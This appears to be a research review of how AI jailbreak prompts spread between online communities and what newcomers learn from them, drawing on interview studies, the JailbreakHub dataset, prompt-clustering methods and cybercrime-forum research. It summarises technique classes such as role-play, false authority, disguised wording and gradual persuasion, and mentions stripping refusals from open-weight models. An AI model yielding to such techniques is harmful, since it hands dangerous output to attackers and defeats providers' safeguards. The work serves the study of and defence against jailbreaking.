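# How jailbreak techniques spread through online communities

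## What a jailbreak is and who shares them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. Typically, a user pastes a block of text in front of a question the model would otherwise refuse, and the model answers it in detail. People first used the word for phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background image or install pirated software, as Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) recall in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, an interview study of people who attack language models.

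Getting around a phone maker's controls took specialist knowledge, but a chatbot jailbreak can be written in ordinary sentences, so anyone who can write can attempt one. Anyone who finds a wording that works can share it by copying the text. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users posted screenshots of successful jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Groups and websites devoted to jailbreaking followed and drew thousands of users, according to *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts circulating online.

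### Where the term stops

Researchers define the term differently, so their counts differ. Shen and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as one that somebody wrote to get past a safeguard. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) thought nobody could reliably measure intention in 2.2 million logged chats. They instead scored each side's language for toxicity and recorded a successful jailbreak wherever both the user and the model passed a threshold. They found 36,288 such conversations, about 1.6% of the total. This test can count an exchange of crude jokes and may miss a polite request for malware that the model fulfils. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) uses a still broader definition that includes "incorrect or inappropriate outputs", which covers ordinary mistakes. Only the narrower sense,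 an input that somebody could copy and reuse, fits a question about how techniques spread.

Calling something a jailbreak can also have legal consequences. In June 2026, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Kate Moussouris's account of the "jailbreak" that had led to an export-control ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to Moussouris, it was a request to fix something.

Prompt injection is the concept closest to jailbreaking. The developer Simon Willison coined the term, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with text from an untrusted source. For example, an employee might give a PDF from outside the company to a chatbot that has access to the office email. Instructions hidden in the file could then steer the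 chatbot, and the employee would be the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. The security company Pillar Security points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two catalogues that security teams rely on, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) has separate entries for prompt injection and "misuse violations", according to the OECD's summary. Shen and colleagues and Inie and colleagues both list prompt injection among the techniques that jailbreakers use. Figures on jailbreaks from different sources may therefore count different things.

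Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can run and alter, can also remove the refusals from the model itself, which produces an uncensored model. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a related laboratory experiment in which researchers shifted a model from refusing to complying by adjusting its internal components. The user of an uncensored model needs no special wording, and the company that released the original cannot recall the copy. Some open models rarely refused even before anyone altered them. With no jailbreak, Dolly, an early open model, answered about 86% of the forbidden questions that Shen and colleagues asked it.

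Stealing an account is also different from jailbreaking. The thief can use another person's subscription, and the provider's records show that person's name, but the model still refuses the same requests.

### Safeguards and the ways round them

Providers, the companies that run the models, use several safeguards at once. They train the model to prefer answers that human raters approve of, including refusals of dangerous requests. Separate filters check the user's input and the model's output, and block text in forbidden categories. Providers can also watch for accounts that show signs of misuse and close them.

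A hosted chatbot runs on the provider's servers, so a change reaches every user without anyone installing anything, and users can keep using an old version only while the provider keeps it running. When OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested fell below a 10% attack success rate, meaning that each got answers to fewer than one in ten forbidden requests. OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, but the researchers inferred one from the drop.

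Creo and colleagues found something similar in a large collection of user chats. In June 2023 the toxicity of the model's replies fell and stayed lower, while the toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to updates to the underlying models. The drop was modest (0.217 on a scale from −1 to 1, where they treat anything under 0.15 as negligible). Toxicity scores are also a poor guide to whether a model still helps with dangerous requests, since that help can be polite.

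Inie and colleagues sorted what their interviewees did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Four broad classes matter most for following how jailbreaks travel:

- Role-play: the user has the model speak as a character, or within a story, where its usual rules supposedly do not apply.
- False authority: the user claims a status, or a special mode of operation, that supposedly lifts the rules.
- Disguised wording: the user hides what the request is about in code, an encoding or an unusual style.
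- Gradual persuasion: the user starts with something harmless and asks for slightly more at each turn.

These classes have lasted longer than the specific wordings. Many of the techniques that interviewees demonstrated around the end of 2022 had stopped working on the popular models by the time Inie and colleagues finished their paper. Yet *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (October 2026) still listed personas, fictional settings, claimed exemptions and persuasion as the recurring strategies. Part of that list comes from 2023 research, so it is better evidence that the categories have lasted than that they all still work. The paper also cites two explanations for why jailbreaks work. A model's drive to complete the task can conflict with its safety constraints, and safety training may not extend to every domain in which the model is capable.

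### The people who share, and why

Trying to get past a refusal is common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. The researchers expected that many people would not recognise the word "jailbreak" as a description of what they did, so they asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the respondent had tried to make it comply anyway. Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 had tried, or about 28% of everyone who answered the question.

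Their reasons split almost evenly among entertainment (121 people), testing the chatbot's limits (129) and wanting a specific piece of information (120), and some people named more than one. One was writing a book with AI help and could not get the model to describe a gory scene. Another thought the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this better than "jailbreaking" does. They counted attempts but did not establish how many succeeded. Nor did they establish how many people used somebody else's prompt, and some may have just rephrased a refused request without ever having visited a forum.

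Inie and colleagues still provide the fullest account of people who post jailbreaks in public. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, starting with the most active voices in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, students, an artist, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems) and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

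Some interviewees were also worried. One wanted to make OpenAI's chief executive less confident by showing how quickly a clever opponent could get past the controls. Others mentioned social credit, and one recalled that about 100,000 people saw a playful post of a rap song rewritten in the style of Chaucer. Another hoped to be offered a job attacking models. Several already did this as paid security work and also enjoyed it.

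Journalists found a similar mood a few months later. Albert, who ran a website where visitors could submit jailbreaks and vote on them, told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. The participants included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors, according to Fortune's reporter. A 2026 journal article, *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, treats confusing a language model on purpose as a creative practice in its own right.

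Other jailbreakers object to the limits themselves. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous prompt-writer who started a Discord group in May 2023 so that jailbreakers could pool their methods, VentureBeat reported. One of Pliny's prompts got ChatGPT to write explicit lyrics and to attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray, requests that many adults would think should be up to them. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Pliny discussed jailbreaking as "liberation" and contrasted "security theater" with real safety. After listening to another interview with Pliny, the education writer Stephen Downes (2025) asked whether guardrails censor users as well as the AI.

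The free-expression argument for publishing jailbreaks is strongest when the forbidden output affects only the person who asked for it, as with most sexual or violent fiction for private reading, and much weaker when the output is working malware. A general-purpose jailbreak works equally well for both, so a person who publishes one to defend free expression cannot control who uses it.

Interviews are least informative about offenders. Inie and colleagues concede that participants were unlikely to disclose anything illegal, and they set out to describe open sharing, which they define as non-malicious. Their finding that sharers meant no harm therefore applies to the people they recruited and can't be extended to everyone who copies what those people post. Shen and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts also appear in underground services that misuse public models.

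### Invention, publication, adoption and harmful use

People discussing jailbreaks often conflate four events: invention, when someone finds an input that works; publication, when someone puts it where others can read it; adoption, when another person uses it; and harmful use, when someone uses the model's output to injure or defraud people. Any of the first three can happen without the next.

The first two often involve different people. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had written a blog post full of jailbreaks, but stressed that most of the examples came from other people and that the interviewee had only collected and analysed them. Albert's website likewise mixed Albert's own prompts with ones from Reddit and other forums. People can also adopt jailbreaks for defence. A member of a company's professional red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weak points, said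 the team had begun with an academic framework, then started again and built a new toolkit for text-producing systems by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months.

A jailbreak can be widely shared and used but cause almost no harm. For example, ten thousand people might copy a prompt that makes a chatbot swear like a pirate, just for a laugh. A ranking of jailbreaks by upvotes would still put that prompt near the top. One interviewee said "who cares" if a user tricks a bot into being rude in a private chat, and that the trouble starts when the output reaches other people.

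A fraudster might find a neglected prompt on the same website, use it to write messages that pose as a bank's, and send them to ten thousand customers. Adoption would rise by only one user, but the harm would be far greater and would not be visible on the website. A fraudster who devised the prompt alone and told nobody could commit the same crime without the technique spreading at all. Deleting the public post would not stop this second fraudster, but the provider could stop both the fraudster and the pirates by blocking the technique. Even then, the fraudster might still be able to write the messages without a chatbot.

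Public data best capture the jailbreaks that people share openly. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had chosen to post where researchers could find them. To find groups on Discord, where users need an invitation link to enter, the researchers searched a public directory and inspected the 20 largest results. This method missed groups that stay out of such directories. Inie and colleagues heard of a Slack workspace open only to invited professional red teamers, and of group chats in which a handful of people traded ideas. Criminals have stronger reasons than these groups to keep their conversations private.

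People who read and copy jailbreaks without posting leave even less evidence. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members in 2023, and Shen and colleagues found prompts there from 183 accounts, roughly one member in seventy. What the other members did with those prompts is unknown, as is the number of people who read the forum without joining. Surveys can reach some people who never post, but they depend on honest answers, and a respondent who admits to using a jailbreak to write a gory scene may not admit to using one for a phishing campaign.

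The link from a shared prompt to a crime is the hardest to observe. Chat logs can show that a model produced something harmful, but Creo and colleagues could not tell from theirs why the user wanted it or what the user did next. Counts of posts, members and votes cannot establish the link either. An investigator would need the provider's record of the conversation, evidence of the offence, and a way to trace the prompt back to where the offender found it.

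## How a jailbreak prompt travels between platforms

In his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers defined diffusion as the process in which members of a social system communicate an innovation to one another through certain channels over time. For jailbreaks, the innovation is a prompt or the idea behind it, the channels are forums, chat servers and websites, and the members are people who use chatbots. Rogers wanted to explain adoption, but most data on jailbreaks record only when and where somebody published a prompt.

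### Person to person, or from one popular source

The writer of a prompt can reach ten people by posting it on a page they all read, which researchers call broadcast, or by sending it to one friend, who sends it to another, and so on until the tenth person has it. *The Message or the Messenger* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2017) describes a measure of this difference called structural virality, which is the average number of steps between any two people in the tree of who got the item from whom. For the writer and ten recipients, a pure broadcast scores about 1.8, because most pairs are two steps apart by way of the writer, while a single chain scores 4.

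Calculating that score requires knowing who passed the item to whom. Chan and colleagues didn't know this for the petitions they studied on the Obama White House's website. They had the time of every signature, but not the emails and conversations that led people to sign, so they looked for evidence of how the petitions spread in the timing. After a broadcast, the rate of signing should jump and then drop. When people persuade one another, it should rise and fall more gradually, since each new group of signers has to pass the petition on.

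Their "exceed ratio" measures this. For each day with more reposts than both the day before and the day after, they subtract the higher of those two neighbouring counts from that day's count. They then add up these differences and divide by the total number of reposts. Suppose users repost a jailbreak 2, 90, 5 and 3 times over four days. The ratio is (90 − 5)/100, or 0.85, which suggests a broadcast. If they repost it 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 times over five days, the ratio is only 0.05.

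The 59 petitions that gathered enough signatures for a White House response averaged 0.15, compared with 0.22 for the 3,623 that fell short. Chan and colleagues inferred that the successful petitions depended less on broadcasts, though they could not check this against the real chains of sharing. They also warn that mass media can produce an S-shaped curve, in which the running total climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Many researchers have taken this curve as a sign of person-to-person spread.

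Voting websites work much like broadcasts. JailbreakChat, where users voted on jailbreaks, put the prompts with the most net votes near the top, so every visitor saw the same few first. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used 188 archived snapshots of the site to simulate which of 76 prompts people would have chosen each day between late February and late December 2023. It assumed that half the choices came from novices, who favour prompts with many votes, and half from experienced users, who favour prompts that are gaining votes quickly. Say an old prompt has 900 votes and is gaining none, while a new one has 100 and is gaining 20 a day. A simulated novice picks the old prompt nine times in ten, and a simulated experienced user always picks the new one.

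In the simulation, different prompts dominated users' daily choices at different times. Piet and colleagues used real votes, but they assumed that users split evenly into two kinds and that votes reflect use. They also treated the day each prompt's net votes peaked as its first day, so the simulation cannot show when a prompt first appeared.

### The JailbreakHub dataset

JailbreakHub, a dataset from Shen and colleagues, is still the fullest record of jailbreaks on several platforms. It covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, so it is now a historical record. The team collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources and classed 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

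| Platform | Sources | All prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 sites | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 datasets | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Shen and colleagues relied largely on users' own labels. On Reddit, for example, they took posts that the poster had tagged as a jailbreak, plus everything in a jailbreaking forum that Reddit has since closed. They then extracted prompts that followed each forum's standard format for sharing, so they would probably have missed any jailbreak pasted loosely into a comment. Three people independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. This suggests that people can identify jailbreaks consistently, but it doesn't establish how often the users' tags were right.

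The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 632 (78.7%) shared only one jailbreak, which led Shen and colleagues to conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. Another 28 accounts (3.5%) shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days. They averaged nine each, or roughly 250 prompts in total, which is up to 18% of the dataset. The most prolific was a Discord account that refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

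These are counts of accounts, though, and one person can have several, so some of the 632 one-time sharers may be regulars who used another name elsewhere. The counts for the individual sources add up to 838, only 35 more than the number of distinct accounts, so few accounts appeared in more than one source. Either different people carried prompts between platforms, or the same people did so under different names.

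### Grouping prompts into families

People tend to edit the prompts they copy, changing a character's name, cutting a paragraph or adding a line to get round the latest refusal. A search for exact copies would miss these edited versions, so Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by similar wording. They call each group a "jailbreak community", a term from network analysis that is easy to misread. As late as October 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cited the study for "131 jailbreak communities" on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which sounds like 131 groups of people rather than 131 prompt families.

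The method has four steps, which two harmless sentences can illustrate: "Feed the cat at noon" and "Feed the dog at noon".

1. Count the edits. Three single-letter replacements turn "cat" into "dog", so the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between the sentences is 3.
2. Convert the distance into a similarity score. A common way is to divide by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. Both sentences have 20 characters, including spaces, so the score is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85.
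3. Link the two texts if the score is above 0.5. These two get a link. "Kitty gets lunch at twelve" means much the same as the first sentence but scores well below 0.5 against it, so it gets none.
4. Sort the linked texts into families with the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every text in a family of its own and moves a text into a neighbour's family whenever this raises a score called modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside families minus the share expected if the links were random. It then treats each family as a single point and repeats the process until no move helps.

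The cat and dog sentences end up in one family, and the kitty sentence stays alone. The 1,405 prompts form about 986,000 possible pairs. The 0.5 threshold kept 0.457% of them, or around 4,500 links, which resulted in 131 families. Shen and colleagues tried three other sorting algorithms, which produced 127, 130 and 140 families, so the total doesn't depend much on that choice. Changing the threshold could matter more, because a stricter one would break up some families and a looser one would merge others.

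As the kitty sentence shows, the method groups prompts by wording, not meaning, so a direct translation of an existing jailbreak would start a new family. The method can also make the opposite error, placing two prompts that barely resemble each other in the same family because a third resembles both.

### How far the families spread

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families averaged two accounts and two sources over 42 days, while the larger ones averaged 24 accounts and seven sources over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing and varying the prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear. Effectiveness can't be the whole explanation, because in the researchers' own tests on GPT-3.5, prompts from outside the biggest families succeeded almost as often as those inside them (64% against 69%).

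Some of the gap between 42 and 208 days also arises because a family with more members tends to look longer-lived, even if nobody was more persistent in sharing it. If people posted prompts on random dates over one year, two posts would be about four months apart on average, while twenty would span almost eleven months.

Jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord before other platforms. Prompts from the earliest large family appeared in a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear in other Reddit forums and on Discord on 9 February. Prompts tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

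One family spread much more slowly. Its first prompt appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023, and the family took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which members explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected. This is the study's best evidence for why a delay occurred, because the members gave the reason themselves. The last prompt in the family dates from 9 September, about two and a half weeks after the family reached Reddit. That timing fits the members' fear of exposure, but one family isn't enough to establish that exposure ended it.

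### From dates to copying

JailbreakHub dates each prompt by its first appearance in the collection, so the prompt may be older. Shen and colleagues cite an account of people jailbreaking ChatGPT on the day of its release, 30 November 2022, more than five weeks before the first post in their earliest large family. Many early examples circulated on Twitter, which the researchers did not monitor. Their closest source was an existing set of 50 prompts that other researchers had extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit, and none of those was a jailbreak.

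Incomplete records can also make it look as if there was a delay when there wasn't. If a prompt appeared on a website on 1 March and on Reddit on 10 March, but the website's records began on 1 April, the data would show Reddit leading by about three weeks when it was actually nine days behind. This kind of error could affect the one-month gap in the earliest large family. Shen and colleagues' prompts from two of their three Reddit forums and one Discord server begin only in February 2023, and those from three more servers begin later. Any variants posted in those places in January would therefore be missing from the data.

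Some of the 23-day lag for websites may simply be time spent in a review queue, since JailbreakChat briefly vetted submissions before listing them, according to Piet and colleagues. If so, that part of the lag is weak evidence of when the site's users first had the prompt.

People can also come up with similar prompts without copying them. Creo and colleagues compared ordinary chats with conversations they classed as jailbreak attempts, using measures of complexity such as vocabulary and readability, and found that most of the differences were negligible. Their toxicity test is loose, but if most attempts are no more elaborate than ordinary conversation, many people could think of "answer as a fictional character" without having read a forum.

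The average jailbreak prompt in JailbreakHub was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), and two strangers are very unlikely to write several hundred words that are more than half alike. Membership in the same family of similar prompts is therefore good evidence of copying, at least for longer prompts, but much weaker evidence of the route. A prompt that appears on Discord on Monday and on Reddit on Friday may have gone from one to the other, or two people may have copied it separately from a tweet. A spelling mistake that first appears in the Discord version and then in the Reddit one would be stronger evidence of the route than the dates.

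Some platforms record part of a prompt's route. *TeraGram* (2026), a dataset of 5.9 billion public Telegram messages from about 712,000 channels and groups between 2015 and 2025, includes data on forwarding. A researcher could use it to follow a jailbreak that users forwarded from channel to channel without having to guess from the wording. The forwarding data would not reveal the source of text that someone pasted into a new message or brought in from Discord. A general collection like this may also lack the channels that criminals use.

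### The shift to prompt-sharing websites

From December 2022 to August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and most of those prompts came from FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues interpreted this as a change in users' habits. They write that FlowGPT users had begun to package jailbreaks with models and release them as a kind of service, which the older communities helped promote.

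The shift is less impressive when the prompts are examined closely. Piet and colleagues wanted to train a detector on JailbreakHub but found its labels inadequate, so they went through the data again. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 supposed jailbreaks. They set aside 1,036 as single-purpose role-play scenarios, all from FlowGPT and often long stories meant to draw explicit content from weakly safeguarded models. Only 938 of the 2,674, about 35%, were universal jailbreaks, to which a user could attach any forbidden request. The rest included instructions on how to use a prompt and harmful requests with no jailbreak.

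Much of the apparent migration may have been a new kind of user arriving on a site that suited them. Two of the large families appeared only on FlowGPT, and their most distinctive words include "explicit" and "rpg" (role-playing game). A role-play story can still be a jailbreak by Shen and colleagues' definition, but one that only ever produces a single erotic scene is no use to somebody who wants malware. A rise in such stories therefore doesn't mean that general-purpose jailbreaks were changing platforms.

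It's hard to say exactly how much, because Piet and colleagues started from 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, more than twice the 1,405 in the original study, so nobody can simply subtract their exclusions from the earlier monthly totals. Shen and colleagues also stopped collecting from Reddit on 30 November 2023 but continued with Discord and FlowGPT into December, the final month. This would raise the websites' share that month even if users hadn't changed where they posted.

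### Where jailbreaks have appeared since 2023

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a successor study. Between January and May 2025, the researchers used software to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site where programmers share code), X and specialist security forums. The software collected 352 candidate prompts, of which 198 remained after the researchers discarded unreadable files and near-duplicates. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, such as by translating it or adding an emotional appeal, and tested the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

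| Where the prompt came from | Prompts | Share of the 198 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

The software monitored X, but the results don't include it. The success rates are far below those in the 2023 tests, but the two sets aren't comparable because they come from different models and one counts the researchers' own rewritings as attempts. Discord prompts did best overall. Their advantage was mostly on Anthropic's models, where 3.9% of attempts succeeded, compared with 1.6% on OpenAI's. GitHub prompts, which were more technical, did better on OpenAI's models. Gasmi and colleagues describe all these differences as small.

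The researchers conclude that people devise and refine jailbreaks on Discord, and that the prompts then move to slower and more formal platforms. That may be right, but their data can't establish it because they took a single snapshot and left tracking prompts over time to future work. Their diagram of a jailbreak passing between platforms shows a hypothetical example in which the prompt starts on a forum and reaches Discord later. They also removed near-duplicates, so if the same jailbreak was on Discord and Reddit, the platform it is attributed to depends on which copy they kept. The paper's figures seem inconsistent too, since it says 2,800 prompts qualify for detailed assessment in one place and gives 352 candidates in another.

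The 2025 data can only partly test whether the 2023 pattern still holds. Reddit and Discord are the only platforms both studies covered, and the balance between them looks similar. Discord supplied 52% of the jailbreaks from the two platforms in JailbreakHub and 58% in the 2025 sample, though both figures depend heavily on which servers and forums the researchers monitored. Gasmi and colleagues monitored no prompt-sharing sites, so their data cannot test the shift to websites. They also took only a single snapshot, which cannot provide a new estimate of the 23-day lag.

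More recent reports describe a wider range of platforms. Open Measures, a company that tracks fringe online communities, found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. The security company Bitsight reported jailbreak activity from July 2025 to July 2026 on forums, GitHub and Telegram, as well as in direct messages and marketplace-style conversations. Shen and colleagues collected nothing from 4chan, GitHub or Telegram, so the newer reports don't show whether jailbreakers moved there after 2023 or were already there. Both companies sell information about online threats, which gives them an incentive to find many.

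Evidence from outside the English-speaking internet is thinner still. Gasmi and colleagues studied only public English-language forums, and none of JailbreakHub's sources was a dedicated Chinese or Russian platform. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes one Russian case. On 10 June 2026, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum claimed to have bypassed the security-topic restrictions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within a day of the model's release, and posted the complete jailbreak file with a demonstration. ZeroFox also quotes a user of another forum who said that low-cost jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots. These forum users' claims don't establish that the prompts worked. If the first claim is true, though, the time from the model's release to a public jailbreak was far shorter than any of the lags between platforms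 in 2023.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a 2026 study, has a much larger sample of 97,895 threads from underground cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, but its research questions concern how offenders adopt AI tools, not how individual prompts move between sites.

What people share may also be changing. Early jailbreaks were mostly text to copy and paste, and Bitsight's researchers say many did not work. They now see users experimenting with software that retries a failed request, sends it to a different model or tests several models at once. Someone could publish such a tool on GitHub and advertise it on Telegram, while the prompts it sends change between attempts. Grouping those prompts by similar wording would then split them into several families, even though they all came from the same tool.

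## What newcomers learn from shared jailbreaks

Someone who pastes a jailbreak copied from Reddit can get a forbidden answer without knowing why the wording works. If the provider blocks the prompt the next day, that person may be stuck, while whoever wrote it may need only a few minutes to repair it. The person who copied the prompt didn't learn how to repair it. Skill transfer happens when one person becomes able to do something because of what another wrote, said or demonstrated.

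A jailbreak prompt is codified knowledge, which people can write down and hand over. Jailbreaking also involves tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. This includes sensing which phrase set off a refusal, what to change, and when to give up and try another model. It also includes judging the answer, since a novice who gets malware code out of a chatbot may not know whether it will run.

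Jailbreakers can write down some of what they know from practice. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) found that most forum conversations about jailbreaking explained how to do it. Some posters shared detailed, ready-to-use prompts, and others explained general principles, such as having the model play a role. A reader who understands the principle can try a new prompt when the old one fails, though probably without much success at first.

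### Learning from people who already do it

The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland argued in the 1940s that people learn crime from those around them, much as they learn anything else. They pick up techniques, motives and justifications. Ronald Akers later developed this idea into social learning theory. As Dupont and colleagues summarise it, people are more likely to offend when they associate with others who offend and approve of offending, and when they expect more reward than punishment. They also imitate what they see others do.

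Suppose a teenager joins a chat server to make a chatbot tell rude jokes. The teenager copies a prompt, posts the result and gets praise, then spends months reading posts by members who excuse bank fraud as a game. According to social learning theory, the praise and the excuses could matter more than the prompt, because they can change what the teenager wants to do.

Criminologists have long used ideas like these to study hackers. Thomas Holt's 2007 article "Subcultural Evolution?" examined how experiences online and offline shape hacker culture. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, which cites Holt, compares the underground communities of the 1990s to craft workshops. Novices began with other people's tools, which they barely understood, and built up their skills over time, while established experts formed a small core. Dupont and colleagues discuss a 2013 study by Richet, who thought that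 hacking spread among young people partly because online peers supported them with tutorials and toolkits.

Many people on these forums never openly discuss committing a crime. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) studied a leaked database of 3.5 million posts from the forum nulled.io, using a language model to classify each thread's opening post as benign, grey or criminal. About a quarter of the opening posts were criminal, but roughly two-thirds of the people who started threads posted only benign or grey ones. The rest usually moved from benign to grey posts before posting anything openly criminal.

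Social learning theory would predict this gradual movement. However, some users may have been offenders from the start and become less guarded. The posts also date from 2015 and 2016, well before ChatGPT, so they only show how people behaved on one such forum before jailbreaks existed.

Dupont and colleagues think social learning theory works best where techniques change slowly, as in street crime or drug use. It explains less about contests in which attackers and defenders keep changing their methods, as they do with jailbreaks.

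### What the Cambridge researchers found

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, looked for signs that AI was helping novices in CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. A search of the archive for AI-related words returned 97,895 threads. The search included any thread with a single post containing "prompt" or "Gemini", so many of these threads have little to do with AI.

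The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that software had identified. A language model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

They had asked the language model to flag threads where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, and it flagged 106, or about 0.1% of the total. When the researchers read those threads, they found that the model had almost always chosen the wrong specific label, so they didn't use the figures, which don't show how often novices succeed. Their conclusion about novices comes from reading what people wrote, without a count of successes and failures.

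Researchers found no significant evidence up to the end of 2025 of novices reporting success with jailbroken chatbots, either for learning or for building working tools. The ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums were an easier option. Novices who did try to write malware with AI sometimes posted the results and were ridiculed. One experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could work an hour a day.

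Skilled users gained more, mostly by saving time. They could break a job into steps, ask for each one and notice when the code was wrong. One member warned that without basic programming knowledge "you won't know what part of the code broke". Skilled users already knew how to search the web for error messages and copy code from reference sites, and the chatbot replaced that work. Many of the success stories came from ordinary jobs and hobby projects, which need no jailbreak.

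AI may also get in the way of learning. A member who had tried many of the tools advised against them, arguing that writing the tedious parts of a program keeps a coder's skills sharp. In similar discussions, others replied that creative and knowledgeable people get more out of AI. The researchers interpret these replies as attempts to preserve hackers' traditional respect for technical skill.

Forum members asked for and shared jailbreaks, but Hughes and colleagues found little discussion of how to prompt a model once it had stopped refusing. They contrast this with AI image-making communities, where people develop prompts together. A novice could therefore find a jailbreak on these forums but little guidance on what to do next.

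The researchers also conclude that new members value the company and shared identity involved in learning to hack as much as the knowledge. Long threads about jailbroken chatbots contained excited speculation and few practical results. Hughes and colleagues compare these threads to other things newcomers do to feel like hackers, such as installing an operating system that hackers favour. The conclusion is plausible, but the quotations offered for it are indirect evidence. In one, a member complains about AI-written posts and says they come to the forum for "human interaction", which doesn't show how that person learned anything.

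Some members saw jailbreaking as a form of social engineering, the hacker's term for manipulating people into giving up information or access. In late 2025, one advised others to approach a forbidden subject gradually, as they would with a person. People with practice at persuading others might therefore find jailbreaking easier to learn. The advice also describes some of that skill, but a reader would still need practice to judge how fast to go.

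### After January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. Members of the underground forums had begun using Claude for coding on a large scale at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. Most used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and the researchers again concluded that only people with existing skills used it effectively.

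Jailbreaks had become more elaborate by then. One that a member described in spring 2026 required extra software and models from two companies, which is much more to reproduce than a block of text. Trade in AI "skills" was also growing. The researchers don't define the term, but it probably refers to reusable instructions that an AI agent follows to do a particular job. If so, experienced users were writing down more of what they knew and selling it, and buyers could use the instructions without fully understanding them.

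The 2026 findings come from a narrower sample. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of them selected by a language model. They had warned that threads selected this way are misleading on their own because they overrepresent long discussions of vibe coding. A separate keyword search found a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026, so the growth in interest is well supported. The finding that novices continued to struggle is less well supported than the equivalent finding for 2022 to 2025.

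CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups and people who only talk privately. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful users may have a reason to keep quiet and that many communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. They argue that real breakthroughs would still have left traces, since members gain status by demonstrating a good method and money by selling one. That argument works well for tools with many potential buyers, but less well for a novice who used a chatbot to commit one fraud and has good reason not to mention it.

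### Curiosity and doubt on the more selective forums

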